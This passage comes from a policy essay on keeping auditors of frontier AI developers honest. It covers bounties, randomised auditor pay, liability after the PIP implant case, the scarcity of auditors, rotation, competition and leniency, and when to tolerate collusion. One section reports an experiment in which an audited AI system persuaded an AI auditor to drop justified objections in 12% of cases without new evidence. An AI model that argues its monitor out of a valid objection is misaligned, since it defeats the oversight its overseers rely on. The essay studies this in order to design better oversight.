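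Bounties also tempt auditors to invent or exaggerate faults, especially when the companies they audit are safe. If the bounty is $2 million and the experts who review claims wrongly confirm 10% of invented faults, an auditor can expect to make $200,000 on average by inventing one. The oversight body could remove this profit by charging about $222,000 for every claim the experts reject. But an honest auditor would then lose money, on average, by reporting a real fault that had less than a 10% chance of being confirmed. The charge would discourage reports of the dangers that are hardest to prove, so the oversight body should let auditors raise suspicions without claiming a bounty.

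The auditor could also extort money from the developer by threatening to report an invented fault. If a confirmed fault would cost the developer $50 million, an invented one costs it $5 million on average, so it might pay up to that amount to prevent the report. The bounty makes the threat more believable because the auditor would profit by carrying it out, while the charge for rejected claims makes it less believable by reducing that expected profit. Duflo and colleagues note that a fixed fee also keeps an assigned auditor from charging a plant as much as the plant would pay to avoid a bad report, though it can't prevent secret demands. Developers need a quick way to appeal and somewhere to report such threats.

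Accuracy bonuses like those in Gujarat give auditors no reason to exaggerate faults, but they work only where a back-check gives a reliable answer.

### Keeping the auditor's pay secret

A developer that wants to bribe an auditor has to guess how much the auditor would lose by accepting. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models a suspect who can bribe an investigator to destroy evidence. The investigator's employer can sometimes gain by making bribery harder, which it does by setting the investigator's incentives at random and telling only the investigator what they are.

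An example with invented numbers shows how this could save money. A developer knows about a fault that it could repair before the audit for $400,000. If it waits and the auditor reports the fault, the repair and the delay will cost it $1 million. The auditor gets a bonus, which it loses if it hides a fault. For simplicity, assume the oversight body always discovers a hidden fault eventually, but too late to undo the developer's gain.

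If every auditor gets a bonus of $200,000, the developer can bribe one for slightly more than that and save almost half the cost of the repair. The bonus has to reach $400,000, the cost of the repair, before bribery stops being cheaper.

Now suppose the oversight body secretly gives two-thirds of auditors a bonus of $100,000 and the other third $400,000. The developer can offer slightly more than either amount:

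- An offer of $100,000 succeeds two times in three. The rest of the time the auditor refuses and reports the fault. The average cost is ⅔ × $100,000 + ⅓ × $1 million = $400,000.
- An offer of $400,000 always succeeds and costs $400,000.

Neither is cheaper than repairing the fault, but the average bonus is $200,000, so the oversight body gets the same deterrence for half the money.

The scheme fails if auditors can prove what their bonus is, because the developer can then pay each one the lowest amount it would accept. The oversight body could give every auditor official letters for both amounts, so that no auditor could prove its bonus by showing one. Or it could vary the chance of a check instead of the pay, by secretly telling some auditors that it will certainly check their next report. That might be easier to defend in public than paying auditors different amounts for the same work.

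Randomising pay saves much less when repairing a fault costs the developer nearly as much as having an auditor report it. Suppose the repair would cause a delay costing $50 million, and a report would cost the developer $60 million. If the oversight body mixed bonuses of $1 million and $50 million, the average bonus would fall only from $50 million to about $42 million, still far more than the body could pay.

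It is also hard to know in advance whether randomising will help. According to *Making corruption harder*, the published version of the paper, that depends on what the two sides already hide from each other, which the employer can't observe. If a developer is already unsure how much an auditor values its reputation, a secret bonus may add little to its uncertainty. The published version therefore includes a method for judging a change of policy from unverified reports of wrongdoing, so an oversight body could try random incentives on a small scale and measure the result.

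### Liability in the breast-implant case

People harmed by a faulty product can sometimes sue the organisation that certified it, and the damages add to what a careless or dishonest auditor stands to lose. These lawsuits can be slow and unpredictable, as in the dispute over breast implants made by the French company PIP. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, first approved PIP's quality controls in 1997. PIP began using an unapproved silicone gel in October 2002. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that month. Thousands of women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

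*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, describes what TÜV Rheinland's auditors could have seen. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years together. It deleted purchases of unapproved gel from its purchasing database but didn't add fake purchases of approved gel. The auditors had checked the purchasing department. The court agreed that this obvious anomaly called for an unannounced visit. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed them. Asking the approved supplier how much gel it had delivered would also have revealed the problem.

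TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP's sophisticated fraud also deceived the health authorities, and that its own job was to verify PIP's procedures rather than test finished implants. The French criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

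Langenbucher recounts that Germany's federal court found that TÜV Rheinland had met its obligations and was entitled to rely on PIP's documents, while the French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. None of these rulings depended on showing that TÜV Rheinland had lied. Negligence is easier to prove than dishonesty, so liability for negligence can also deter dishonest auditors, who would otherwise claim to have made an innocent mistake.

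Compensation took much longer. In February 2021 an appeals court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the number of plaintiffs at more than 13,000. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence in 2023 but overturned the award in the case before it. The appeals court had held the company responsible for implants from April 2001, which was before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have uncovered it. In January 2026 a court in Toulon awarded 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports that earlier payments had been advances and that the women's lawyer expects more rulings over the next two years.

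These final awards came 21 years after the November 2004 audit. At 5% interest, $10 million in damages due in 21 years is equivalent to about $3.6 million today. If the auditor also thinks it has an even chance of winning in court, its expected cost falls to $1.8 million, and the chance that nobody ever discovers the fault lowers it further. An oversight body that wants liability to deter auditors needs faster procedures and a clear statement of what auditors owe to the public.

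AI cases would also differ in who could pay damages. The implant manufacturer was bankrupt and its certifier was a large company, so suing the certifier made sense. The leading AI developers are far richer than the specialists who audit them, so victims would probably sue the developer first. Suing a small nonprofit auditor would add little to the victims' compensation.

Langenbucher gives several reasons not to make AI auditors pay for harm regardless of fault. Terms such as "fairness" have no settled meaning in AI, so an auditor can't be sure what it has to find. Auditors usually see only part of a system, while the public may take a certificate as approval of the whole. Auditors worried about lawsuits might also recommend excessive precautions.

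The duty the French courts enforced avoids some of these problems because it depends on evidence the auditor could have seen. Suppose a developer tells its auditor about three large training runs, but the computing records it hands over show four. The auditor may not have the skill to find a hidden flaw in a model, but it can ask about the fourth run. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, French rulings in 2024 again held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections or inspections prompted by the facts. EU rules now require surprise visits to makers of medical devices, so auditors have a clear duty and don't have to judge when a visit is necessary.

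The EU's AI Act requires the private bodies that certify high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. Langenbucher finds it unclear whether the insurance has to cover harm to the public, and thinks it more likely covers only claims by the certified companies. Wider cover would help victims of an auditor that couldn't pay, but an auditor whose insurer pays every claim has less reason to be careful. An oversight body could require the auditor to pay the first part of each claim itself, up to an amount it could afford.

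## Making the rules work with only a few auditors

The threat of losing its right to audit gives an auditor a strong reason to be honest, but only if the auditor believes the oversight body would carry it out. If only three organisations can audit the leading AI developers and the body bans one, the other two may be unable to take over its work. Some models would then be released late or without an audit. The auditor knows this too, so it may doubt that the body would ban it.

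### When removal is an empty threat

In the honesty condition, p × q × (V + L) ≥ B, V is the future profit an auditor loses if the oversight body removes it for lying. If the auditor is sure it would keep its licence, V is effectively zero, however much its future audits are worth, so only the fine, L, can deter it.

The auditor in the earlier example could gain $1 million by lying, expected $5 million in future profit and had a 10% chance of exposure. A $5 million fine was enough to keep it honest. Once it stops fearing removal, the fine has to be $10 million, and without a fine no rate of checks would deter it. But $10 million is all this auditor owns, so the fine would put it out of business, which the oversight body wanted to avoid. The body can credibly threaten only a fine that the auditor would survive. If the largest such fine is $3 million, the body has to check two-thirds of reports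 instead of 20%.

A developer that must have an audit and has only three auditors to choose from can't easily punish a strict one by leaving, so B may fall too. This helps only where the law requires an audit. At present, a developer that dislikes every available auditor can go without an audit.

American regulators have faced a similar shortage since 2002, when Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. By then the four audited 78% of American public companies, which made 99% of all public company sales, according to Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future*. In a survey for *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO) quoted by beSpacific, 82% of the largest companies said they had at most three firms to choose from. PLANSPONSOR's *No Action Needed for Public Co. Audit Market Dominance* reports that none of the proposals for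 reducing this concentration had wide support.

In 2005 prosecutors had a strong criminal case against KPMG, one of the four. The firm admitted a fraud involving tax shelters that, according to court papers, had cost the United States at least $2.5 billion. A conviction would have barred it from working for public companies, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG Agrees to $456M Shelter Settlement*. The government instead agreed to defer the charge and later drop it if KPMG met its terms. KPMG had to pay $456 million, close two of its tax practices and accept an independent monitor for three years, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). Prosecutors also charged nine individuals, including six former partners.

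*KPMG Avoids Potential Collapse* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) reports that outside observers thought the deal was tough enough to deter misconduct while preserving one of the four firms. But the shortage of auditors may not have been the government's main reason for the deal. The attorney general spoke of protecting innocent workers, and *Tax fraud* (Rediff, 2005) also reports that prosecutors wanted to avoid the job losses that followed Andersen's prosecution. More generally, *The Audit Industry* (Ascher, 2008) says regulators seemed inhibited about imposing severe penalties on the four firms.

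The $456 million penalty was large but not overwhelming, given that KPMG had earned $128 million in fees from the shelters. A firm that considered only those two sums would expect to profit from such a scheme if it thought its chance of getting caught was below 28%. Ten years later, staff in KPMG's audit business were using the inspectors' stolen list. The list scheme involved a different part of the firm, so it is only weak evidence that the settlement failed to deter misconduct.

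### Rotation, revenue limits and second opinions

Rotation is meant to stop an auditor and a developer from growing too close. If 20 auditors take turns and each serves for three years, an auditor that leaves a developer won't return for 57 years. With three auditors, it returns after six. Each of the three also takes over from one rival and hands over to another, so each has a reason to overlook its predecessor's mistakes in the hope that its successor will do the same for it.

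A lottery among three auditors still stops the developer from picking the most lenient. But the developer can try to win favor with all three beforehand by offering them consulting work or free use of its models. Conflicts of interest and full schedules also reduce the number of candidates. If each auditor has a 30% chance of being unavailable, at most one will be available about 22% of the time. With ten auditors, that would almost never happen.

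Limits on the share of income an auditor can earn from one client are just as hard to apply. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below either figure. A 10% limit requires at least ten clients, and a 15% limit at least seven. Only six companies signed the White House accord. An auditor that worked for only those six, at equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. If three auditors divided the six equally, each auditor would have two clients and get half its income from each.

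Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client, or that auditors could earn money from other clients and activities. An auditor with two clients paying $1 million each would need $8 million of other income to keep each client's share to 10%. If it earned that money by consulting for AI companies, the limit would create a new conflict of interest.

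A developer has power over an auditor when it can take away some of the auditor's income. If the oversight body assigns auditors for fixed terms and a compulsory levy funds them, an auditor can earn half its income from auditing one developer without needing that developer's goodwill. The body could therefore set no limit on fees for assigned audits and a very low limit on anything the developer controls, such as consulting contracts and free computing.

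Second opinions are also less independent in a small field. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Someone who works with another auditor's staff may hesitate to call their report dishonest, though such collaboration is normal among specialists and no sign of collusion. Paying auditors by peer prediction would be riskier too, because auditors who know each other can more easily settle on always reporting a pass. The oversight body could hide the first auditor's name from the second, but with only three auditors the second could often guess it.

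### When more auditors mean more leniency

Licensing more auditors would ease all these problems, but it can also make auditors more lenient. The clearest evidence comes from car emissions tests in New York State, where owners choose among thousands of licensed private garages. Because the state fixes the price of a test, a garage can't compete on price, but it can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. It has a reason to do this, since a loyal customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

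*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so this is equivalent to passing roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The relationship held after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

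Two comparisons suggest that the rise came from cheating to keep customers. It appeared among cars built before 2001, whose results mechanics could fake more easily under a looser testing rule, but not among newer cars. It also didn't appear at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't definitively show that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open.

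New York could easily remove dishonest garages because it had so many others. In 2010 it inspected every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Yet leniency still rose with competition, so a credible threat of removal is not enough when checks seldom expose a false result and customers can easily switch garages.

Credit rating is a second case. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated American corporate bond ratings until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares the older agencies' ratings under weaker and stronger competition.

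Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better. With stricter statistical controls, the figure was one in nine. The ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would fail to repay their debts. In one test, companies with a low, "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely as those with a good rating to default within three years when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

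Becker and Milbourn doubt that companies were shopping for good ratings, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly all these bonds whether or not the issuer paid. They think competition more likely reduced the profits the older agencies expected from a good reputation, lowering V in the honesty condition and giving the agencies less reason to protect that reputation.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite one study in which it improved stock analysts' work, and another in which a second agency's arrival improved ratings of insurance companies. But investors indirectly pay stock analysts, whose short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong. AI auditing is more like bond rating, because the audited company often pays and mistakes may take years to emerge.

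Deterrence can therefore be weak with either very few or very many auditors. In this invented example, the auditors split $30 million of future profit equally. The last column multiplies each auditor's share by the chance that the oversight body would actually remove that auditor for a proven lie.

| Number of auditors | Future profit of each | Chance of removal for a proven lie | Expected loss |
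|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $15 million | 0% | $0 |
| 3 | $10 million | 20% | $2 million |
| 6 | $5 million | 80% | $4 million |
| 15 | $2 million | 100% | $2 million |
| 30 | $1 million | 100% | $1 million |

Deterrence is strongest here with six auditors. In practice, the best number would depend on how quickly the remaining auditors could take over a banned rival's work. Becker and Milbourn likewise conclude that reputation seems to work best with modest competition.

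Whether another auditor helps also depends on who gives it work. If developers choose their auditors, a new one gives them another chance to find leniency, and it may be especially lenient because it has no clients yet. If the oversight body assigns the work, a new auditor can't win any by being lenient. Its presence also makes the threat of removal more credible and the lottery harder to prepare for. The body can also set fees high enough that each auditor still has something to lose. New York's fleet garages, which didn't compete for customers, are some evidence for assigning the work, but they tested their own organisations' vehicles, so they were hardly independent.

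The oversight body should therefore take control of which auditor is assigned to each developer before it licenses many more auditors. If it can't, a few closely watched auditors may be safer than many competing for the same developers.

### How many auditors the work can support

Brundage and colleagues estimate costs for their four levels of assurance, though they call the estimates very uncertain. An audit at the lowest level typically examines one system for a few weeks and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the second level takes months, also covers the company's wider practices, and might cost $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

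These figures are a rough estimate of the cost of a small regime for six developers. The number of audits, the cost of the checks and the size of the public team are assumptions.

| Yearly work | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One second-level audit of each developer | 6 × $1 million | $6.0 million |
| Three lowest-level audits for each developer | 18 × $450,000 | $8.1 million |
| Checks on the auditors | One-fifth of the audit costs | $2.8 million |
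| A public team that can take over an audit | 10 people × $500,000 | $5.0 million |
| Total | | $21.9 million |

Money would not be the main obstacle. In six months, METR alone raised commitments worth more than three times this total. But at $500,000 a year per specialist, close to the highest salary METR has advertised, the $14.1 million for audits would pay for only 28 people, fewer than METR already employs.

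Three auditors could have about nine specialists each. Ten would have fewer than three each, and even three specialists would struggle to cover biology, hacking and company governance. So the number of auditors may stay small even if the field is well funded, unless auditors also find work outside the leading developers or governments require deeper audits. Third-level audits, at $5 million per developer, would bring in $30 million a year, enough for 60 specialists, but they aren't yet feasible.

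### Penalties short of removal

An oversight body deters an auditor more with a small penalty it would impose than with a large one it wouldn't. The KPMG settlement offers several models for smaller penalties. An oversight body could bar an AI auditor from one kind of work, place a monitor in its office, or reassign some of the developers it audits to other auditors.

In the earlier example, each of the auditor's five clients was worth $1 million in future profit. If the auditor knows it would lose two of them over a proven lie, it risks losing $2 million on top of the $3 million fine it could survive. The oversight body then has to check 40% of reports instead of two-thirds. The other auditors would need room for only two more developers.

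The body could also punish the people responsible. If it bars a lead auditor from signing reports for five years, the firm can keep working under someone else. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves results. But in a very small field, an individual can be as hard to replace as a firm. In that case, the body could let the barred auditor do supervised technical work without any say over the conclusions.

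Criminal cases against individuals can fail even when the firm admits guilt. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG* reports that 16 former KPMG partners still faced trial when the court dropped the charge against the firm in January 2007. Later that year, a judge dismissed the charges against 13 defendants because prosecutors had pressured KPMG to stop paying their legal fees. An oversight body that could suspend individuals itself would not have to rely entirely on prosecutors.

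If an auditor has to close, its staff and contracts can move elsewhere. The four surviving accounting firms absorbed Andersen's business, so its former clients still had auditors, but competition fell. CorpWatch's *KPMG Partners Lucked Out* cites a Harvard doctoral student's calculation that this raised a standard index of market concentration by 455 points. If the firms had bought the business, a rise of more than 50 would have been objectionable under antitrust guidelines. An AI oversight body could reduce this problem by moving a closed auditor's staff into a new organisation under different managers.

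### Splitting an audit between organisations

An auditor is easier to replace if it does only part of the job. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for particular parts. The oversight body could then remove a dishonest biology specialist without restarting the security review. An auditor that wanted to hide a fault might also have to persuade several organisations to keep quiet.

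Split audits can also use people whose ties would disqualify them from leading one. Someone who recently left a developer could carry out a narrow technical task while an independent lead auditor drew the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the audited developer, but would let people in supporting roles hold them if they disclosed them.

That exception is risky when one specialist supplies the most important evidence, because the lead auditor may not know enough to challenge it. The lead could also be a front for a subcontractor that does all the work. The oversight body should therefore approve the important subcontractors itself and receive their findings directly, so that the lead auditor can't leave out inconvenient findings.

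### Keeping a replacement ready

The threat of removing an auditor becomes believable again if someone else is ready to finish its work. A public auditor of last resort would be a government team that takes over when the oversight body suspends a private auditor. The team could be small because it wouldn't need to audit every developer at once. If three private auditors had about nine specialists each, the ten public employees in the example budget could temporarily replace any one auditor. Between emergencies they could do back-checks, which would keep their skills current and familiarise them with the developers' systems.

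Stein and colleagues argue that a public body's lack of flexibility matters less in a concentrated industry. A government would struggle to match its staff to the work if it had to audit thousands of changing companies, but it can plan ahead for six large developers. The team would still need security clearance and access agreements before an emergency, or it would spend the first months getting them.

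Secondments, in which an employer lends staff for a fixed period, could add specialists that the public team can't afford to keep. Universities are a promising source, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to take part in audits. Staff on loan from a developer know more about how frontier models work, but they may favor the employer they will return to. If they examine a rival, they might exaggerate its faults or learn its secrets. It would be safer for them to explain methods and build tools than to judge a particular company.

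Foreign auditors could also add to the pool. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models, and its staff don't depend on the American officials who oversee domestic auditors. But they may have loyalties of their own, and a government may not want another state's employees to study its most advanced technology. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information. Governments could agree in advance which tests a visiting team may run on the developer's premises and what it may take home.

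### Raising requirements as capacity grows

A law that requires more audits than honest auditors can perform encourages auditors to cut corners. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to start at the lowest level of assurance and the most advanced developers to move to the second level soon afterwards. They also want public reports at least every quarter on the number and quality of auditors and audits.

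An oversight body could use these reports to decide when to tighten the rules. For example, it might require second-level audits once five unconnected auditors could perform them, and rotation once eight could. It would need to check for connections between auditors as well as count licences, because two auditors that share key staff or rely on the same donor provide less independence than two unconnected ones.

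Developers could exploit such a rule by hiring auditors' best employees, which would keep capacity below the threshold and postpone the stricter requirements. A fixed deadline would remove that incentive. If there were still too few private auditors by then, the public team could audit the riskiest systems first.

### AI tools as extra auditors

AI tools could let a few people do more auditing by repeating automated tests, comparing a report with the records behind it, and searching documents for contradictions. Unlike human auditors, the tools can't be swayed by the prospect of a job at the developer. An oversight body can run as many copies as it can afford, but the extra copies don't provide independent opinions.

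Two human auditors who each miss 20% of faults would both miss only 4% if their mistakes were unrelated. If two AI tools each miss 20%, but half of those faults are of a kind neither can detect, together they would still miss about 11%, and adding more tools with the same blind spot could never bring that below 10%. These numbers are invented, but copies of one model are likely to share many weaknesses. Tools that use different models may also share weaknesses if developers trained the models on similar data. People with the same training have this problem too, so the best pairing may be an AI tool and a person who works differently.

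An AI auditor can also spot a fault and then let the audited system persuade it to drop the objection. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases, such as approving purchases and disclosing a model's weaknesses. One AI system made a decision with slightly too little evidence to satisfy the policy. A second audited the decision and gave a first verdict. In most cases, the first system could reply before the final verdict.

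The auditor dropped a justified objection in 12% of cases after the audited system replied without new evidence. Often it noted the missing evidence as a caveat and approved the decision anyway. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced the figure to 4%. When the audited system had no chance to reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 decisions. If the true rate were 12%, that result would still occur about 4% of the time, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

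Banning replies would prevent this kind of persuasion, but it would also stop developers from correcting real mistakes. The researcher who ran the experiment suggests that an auditor should withdraw an objection only after receiving evidence that answers it or explaining why the missing evidence is no longer necessary. The researcher concedes that this rule could exclude good arguments based on facts the auditor already has. An oversight body could let the AI tool raise objections but allow only a person to withdraw them, and keep each objection and the reason for withdrawing it on file.

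The choice of model also matters, because the strongest models belong to the companies under audit. A developer could change its model or withdraw access, and might have trained it to assess the company's practices favourably. The oversight body could instead run its tools on a model with public weights. Once the body has a copy, no developer can alter it or take it back, but the model may be less capable than the systems it has to examine.

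## Deciding when to tolerate collusion

Every way of keeping auditors honest costs money or takes up the time of scarce specialists. An oversight body's first few back-checks may prevent a lot of harm, but stopping the last few false reports can take more resources than preventing their harm is worth. The body is then better off tolerating some collusion. Collusion remains illegal, and the body still punishes any false report it discovers, but it stops paying to prevent every one and relies less on the reports it receives.

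### Paying auditors who would have been honest anyway

Tirole concluded that a principal never needs to allow collusion. Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo (2016), in *The microeconomics of corruption*, note that this conclusion can fail when the principal doesn't know how corruptible the supervisor is. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, studied that case. Their principal uses an auditor's report in setting the terms for a manager who has private information. Some auditors are honest and some are dishonest, and the principal can't tell them apart. It can choose between two policies:

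1. It can deter collusion by offering auditors enough to make even a dishonest one refuse the manager's bribe. It then has to pay the honest auditors too, although they would have refused anyway.
2. It can allow collusion and save that money. Dishonest auditors then sell their silence, so the manager has less reason to fear punishment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 AI systems have a serious fault, an honest auditor finds 80% of faults, and a developer would pay up to $5 million to hide one. To outbid the developer, the oversight body offers $5 million for every confirmed fault. All the auditors now report honestly, so the body pays $80 million for 16 faults. If 90% of auditors are honest without a reward, they would have reported 14.4 of those faults on average anyway. The body has therefore spent $80 million to learn about 1.6 additional faults.

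| Share of auditors who are honest | Extra faults reported per 100 audits | Cost of each extra fault reported |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.16 | $500 million |
| 90% | 1.6 | $50 million |
| 50% | 8 | $10 million |
| 10% | 14.4 | $5.6 million |

Deterrence is least worthwhile when nearly everyone is already honest. Kofman and Lawarree's result fits this pattern. As Bac and Bag (2005) summarise it in *Beneficial Collusion in Corruption Control*, the principal may prefer to allow collusion if the auditor is more likely to be honest than dishonest.

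Kofman and Lawarree also found that allowing collusion is always best when the punishment is high enough. Suppose a developer could save $4 million by skipping a safety measure, and a dishonest auditor would keep quiet for almost nothing. If half of auditors are honest, the developer has a 40% chance of being reported, so a fine of more than $10 million deters it. If only a tenth are honest, the chance is 8% and the fine has to exceed $50 million. A heavy fine can therefore make up for a shortage of honest auditors, but it also makes bribery more expensive to prevent, as Kofman and Lawarree showed in 1993.

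This reasoning works only if the developer knows what it is hiding, as the manager in the model does. A fine can't get a developer to fix a flaw it hasn't noticed. Developers often don't know what their AI models can do, and finding out is one of the main reasons to have an audit.

The manager must also not know which kind of auditor he will get. Henke (2015), in *Honest Agents in a Corrupt Equilibrium*, explains that the principal can offer terms under which the manager does badly with an honest auditor and well with a dishonest one. He will accept if the terms are good enough on average, but he would refuse if he knew his auditor was honest. In Henke's model, taxpayers know in advance whether they can bribe their way out of trouble. Those who can't need more lenient terms, but those who can will claim the same terms. If few taxpayers are honest, the tax authority does best by letting the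 poorer honest ones drop out, so a small increase in honesty reduces its revenue.

A developer that picks its own auditor usually has some idea how strict that auditor is. In a voluntary scheme like California's, a developer can also stay out if it expects a strict auditor. The 1996 result therefore applies better where audits are compulsory and the oversight body assigns the auditors.

A public body should also count the cost of rewards differently from a private company. The $80 million in the example goes to auditors and isn't lost to society. If each dollar raised through taxes does 30 cents of damage to the economy, the real cost is $24 million, or $15 million for each extra fault when 90% of auditors are honest. Back-checks, however, use real resources, because the people who do them could be auditing something else.

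### Deterring some dishonest auditors but not all

Dishonest auditors may differ in how much it takes to corrupt them. Auriol (2004), in *The Cost of Corruption in Procurement and Public Purchase*, models this by assuming that a dollar of illegal income is worth less than a dollar to most officials, because of conscience or fear. Auriol reads the 1996 paper as showing that designing rules around the most dishonest people costs too much.

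In the example with 90% honest auditors, suppose that six of the ten dishonest auditors in every 100 value an illegal dollar at 20 cents, and the other four value it at a full dollar. A $1 million reward is enough to make the six refuse a $5 million bribe. It costs $15.4 million per 100 audits and leads to about one more reported fault, or about $16 million per extra fault. Raising the reward to $5 million would also deter the other four, but each additional fault reported would then cost $101 million. If a missed fault does $50 million of harm on average, the oversight body should pay the smaller reward and tolerate collusion by the other four.

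Sometimes there is no choice but to tolerate collusion. *Corruption under moral hazard* describes a tax agency that can eliminate bribery with enough investigations, high enough rewards and steep enough penalties. The paper adds that if something limits the rewards and penalties, some bribery will remain even under a sensible policy. Small AI auditors create such a limit because they can't pay large fines.

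### Tolerating the hope of a job

The prospect of working for a developer tempts auditors to be lenient, but it may also make them better at their work. Che (1995) argues in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* that a regulator who wants an industry job will learn skills that are also useful in regulating, and may regulate more aggressively to show the company how capable she is.

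Che's third argument is that a regulator who hopes to be paid for her silence looks harder for problems, because she needs a finding to withhold. Some of these deals then fall through, and she reports what she found.

Tolerating collusion exposes more faults only if the hope of a bribe makes auditors work much harder and enough of the deals to hide faults fail. In an invented example, an auditor with no hope of a bribe makes little effort and finds 30% of faults, all of which it reports. An auditor hoping for bribes finds 80%, but reports a fault only when the deal to hide it fails. It reports 40% of all faults if half of its deals fail, but only 20% if a quarter do. With these numbers, collusion helps only if more than 37.5% of deals fail. Deals between an AI developer and an auditor that expect to work together for years would probably fail less often than that. An oversight body can also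 encourage effort more safely by planting faults and paying auditors to find them.

The arguments about jobs are more plausible, but the evidence is mixed. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) describes research using two decades of employment records for 22 million US federal employees. US law restricts what senior officials may do for a year after they leave, but only if they earned more than a certain salary. The researchers found an unusual number of employees earning just below that threshold, which suggests that some gave up pay to avoid the restrictions. Regulators just below the threshold pursued fewer enforcement actions and reduced the cost of complying with many rules.

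If regulators mainly impressed future employers by being tough, the opposite should have happened. The comparison covers regulators who cared enough about outside jobs to limit their salaries, so the result may not apply to others. It also doesn't show whether hoping for an outside job made these regulators more skilled.

*Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2024) studied 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies. More than half of the companies had at least one who had worked for a federal agency. Companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency in the previous two years, which Emery and Faccio attribute to the regulator's knowledge. But the simpler contracts signed after these appointments were more likely to be renegotiated, which increased the government's costs. The study supports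 the idea that regulators have skills companies want, but those skills don't necessarily benefit the public after the regulators leave their agencies.

Closing the revolving door between regulators and industry has drawbacks. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out that regulators may accept lower salaries if they expect well-paid industry jobs later, and that companies can make good use of former regulators' expertise. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that a rule on such jobs that depends on what the regulator reported is usually more efficient than a blanket ban.

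An AI oversight body could apply this by making lead auditors wait a year before joining a developer whose system they passed, while letting those who reported a serious fault join immediately. This would remove the reward for a false pass, but it would also penalise auditors who honestly passed a sound system and might tempt others to exaggerate faults.

A simpler rule would bar a lead auditor from joining a developer for a year after auditing it, but not from joining the others. With six leading developers, five would still be open, so the auditor would have nearly as much reason to learn skills the industry values. The auditor would lose only the job they could get by flattering the company they audited.

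### Bribery or extortion

Rewards that stop auditors from hiding faults can also encourage them to threaten developers with reports of faults that don't exist. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, argue that a principal may have to allow bribery to prevent extortion, but should never allow extortion. A bribe is at least paid by someone who has broken the rules, while extortion takes money from people who have behaved well and so weakens their reason to do so.

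Whether the principal should tolerate bribery depends on how easy the evidence is to fake. If nobody can forge it, the principal should deter bribery. If the auditor and the audited company can forge it together, the principal needs an additional reward to prevent forgery, and that reward makes the threat of extortion believable. An AI developer and its auditor could together produce convincing false test results. This would be harder if the oversight body already had a copy of the model and could repeat any test, so better records weaken the case for tolerating bribery.

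Auriol instead considers bribery worse than extortion in government purchasing. Extortion only moves part of the supplier's profit to an official, while a bribe can make the government buy from the wrong company. AI safety is closer to this case when a model has a serious fault, because an extorted developer loses money but a bribed auditor leaves a dangerous model in use. Extortion would still do damage, since developers would have less reason to make safe models if they had to pay auditors even when their models were safe.

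Bac and Bag describe a case in which a government might prefer a dishonest supervisor. An official takes bribes to issue licences to unqualified applicants. If the supervisor catches him, the official can pay the supervisor to avoid a penalty such as dismissal or prison. The supervisor works hard in the hope of this payment, without any reward from the government, and the risk of having to pay discourages the official from issuing bad licences. The result relies on penalties that bring in no money for the government. A dishonest AI auditor would similarly search for faults in the hope that the developer would pay for silence, but the payment wouldn't fix the faults.

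### The break-even harm

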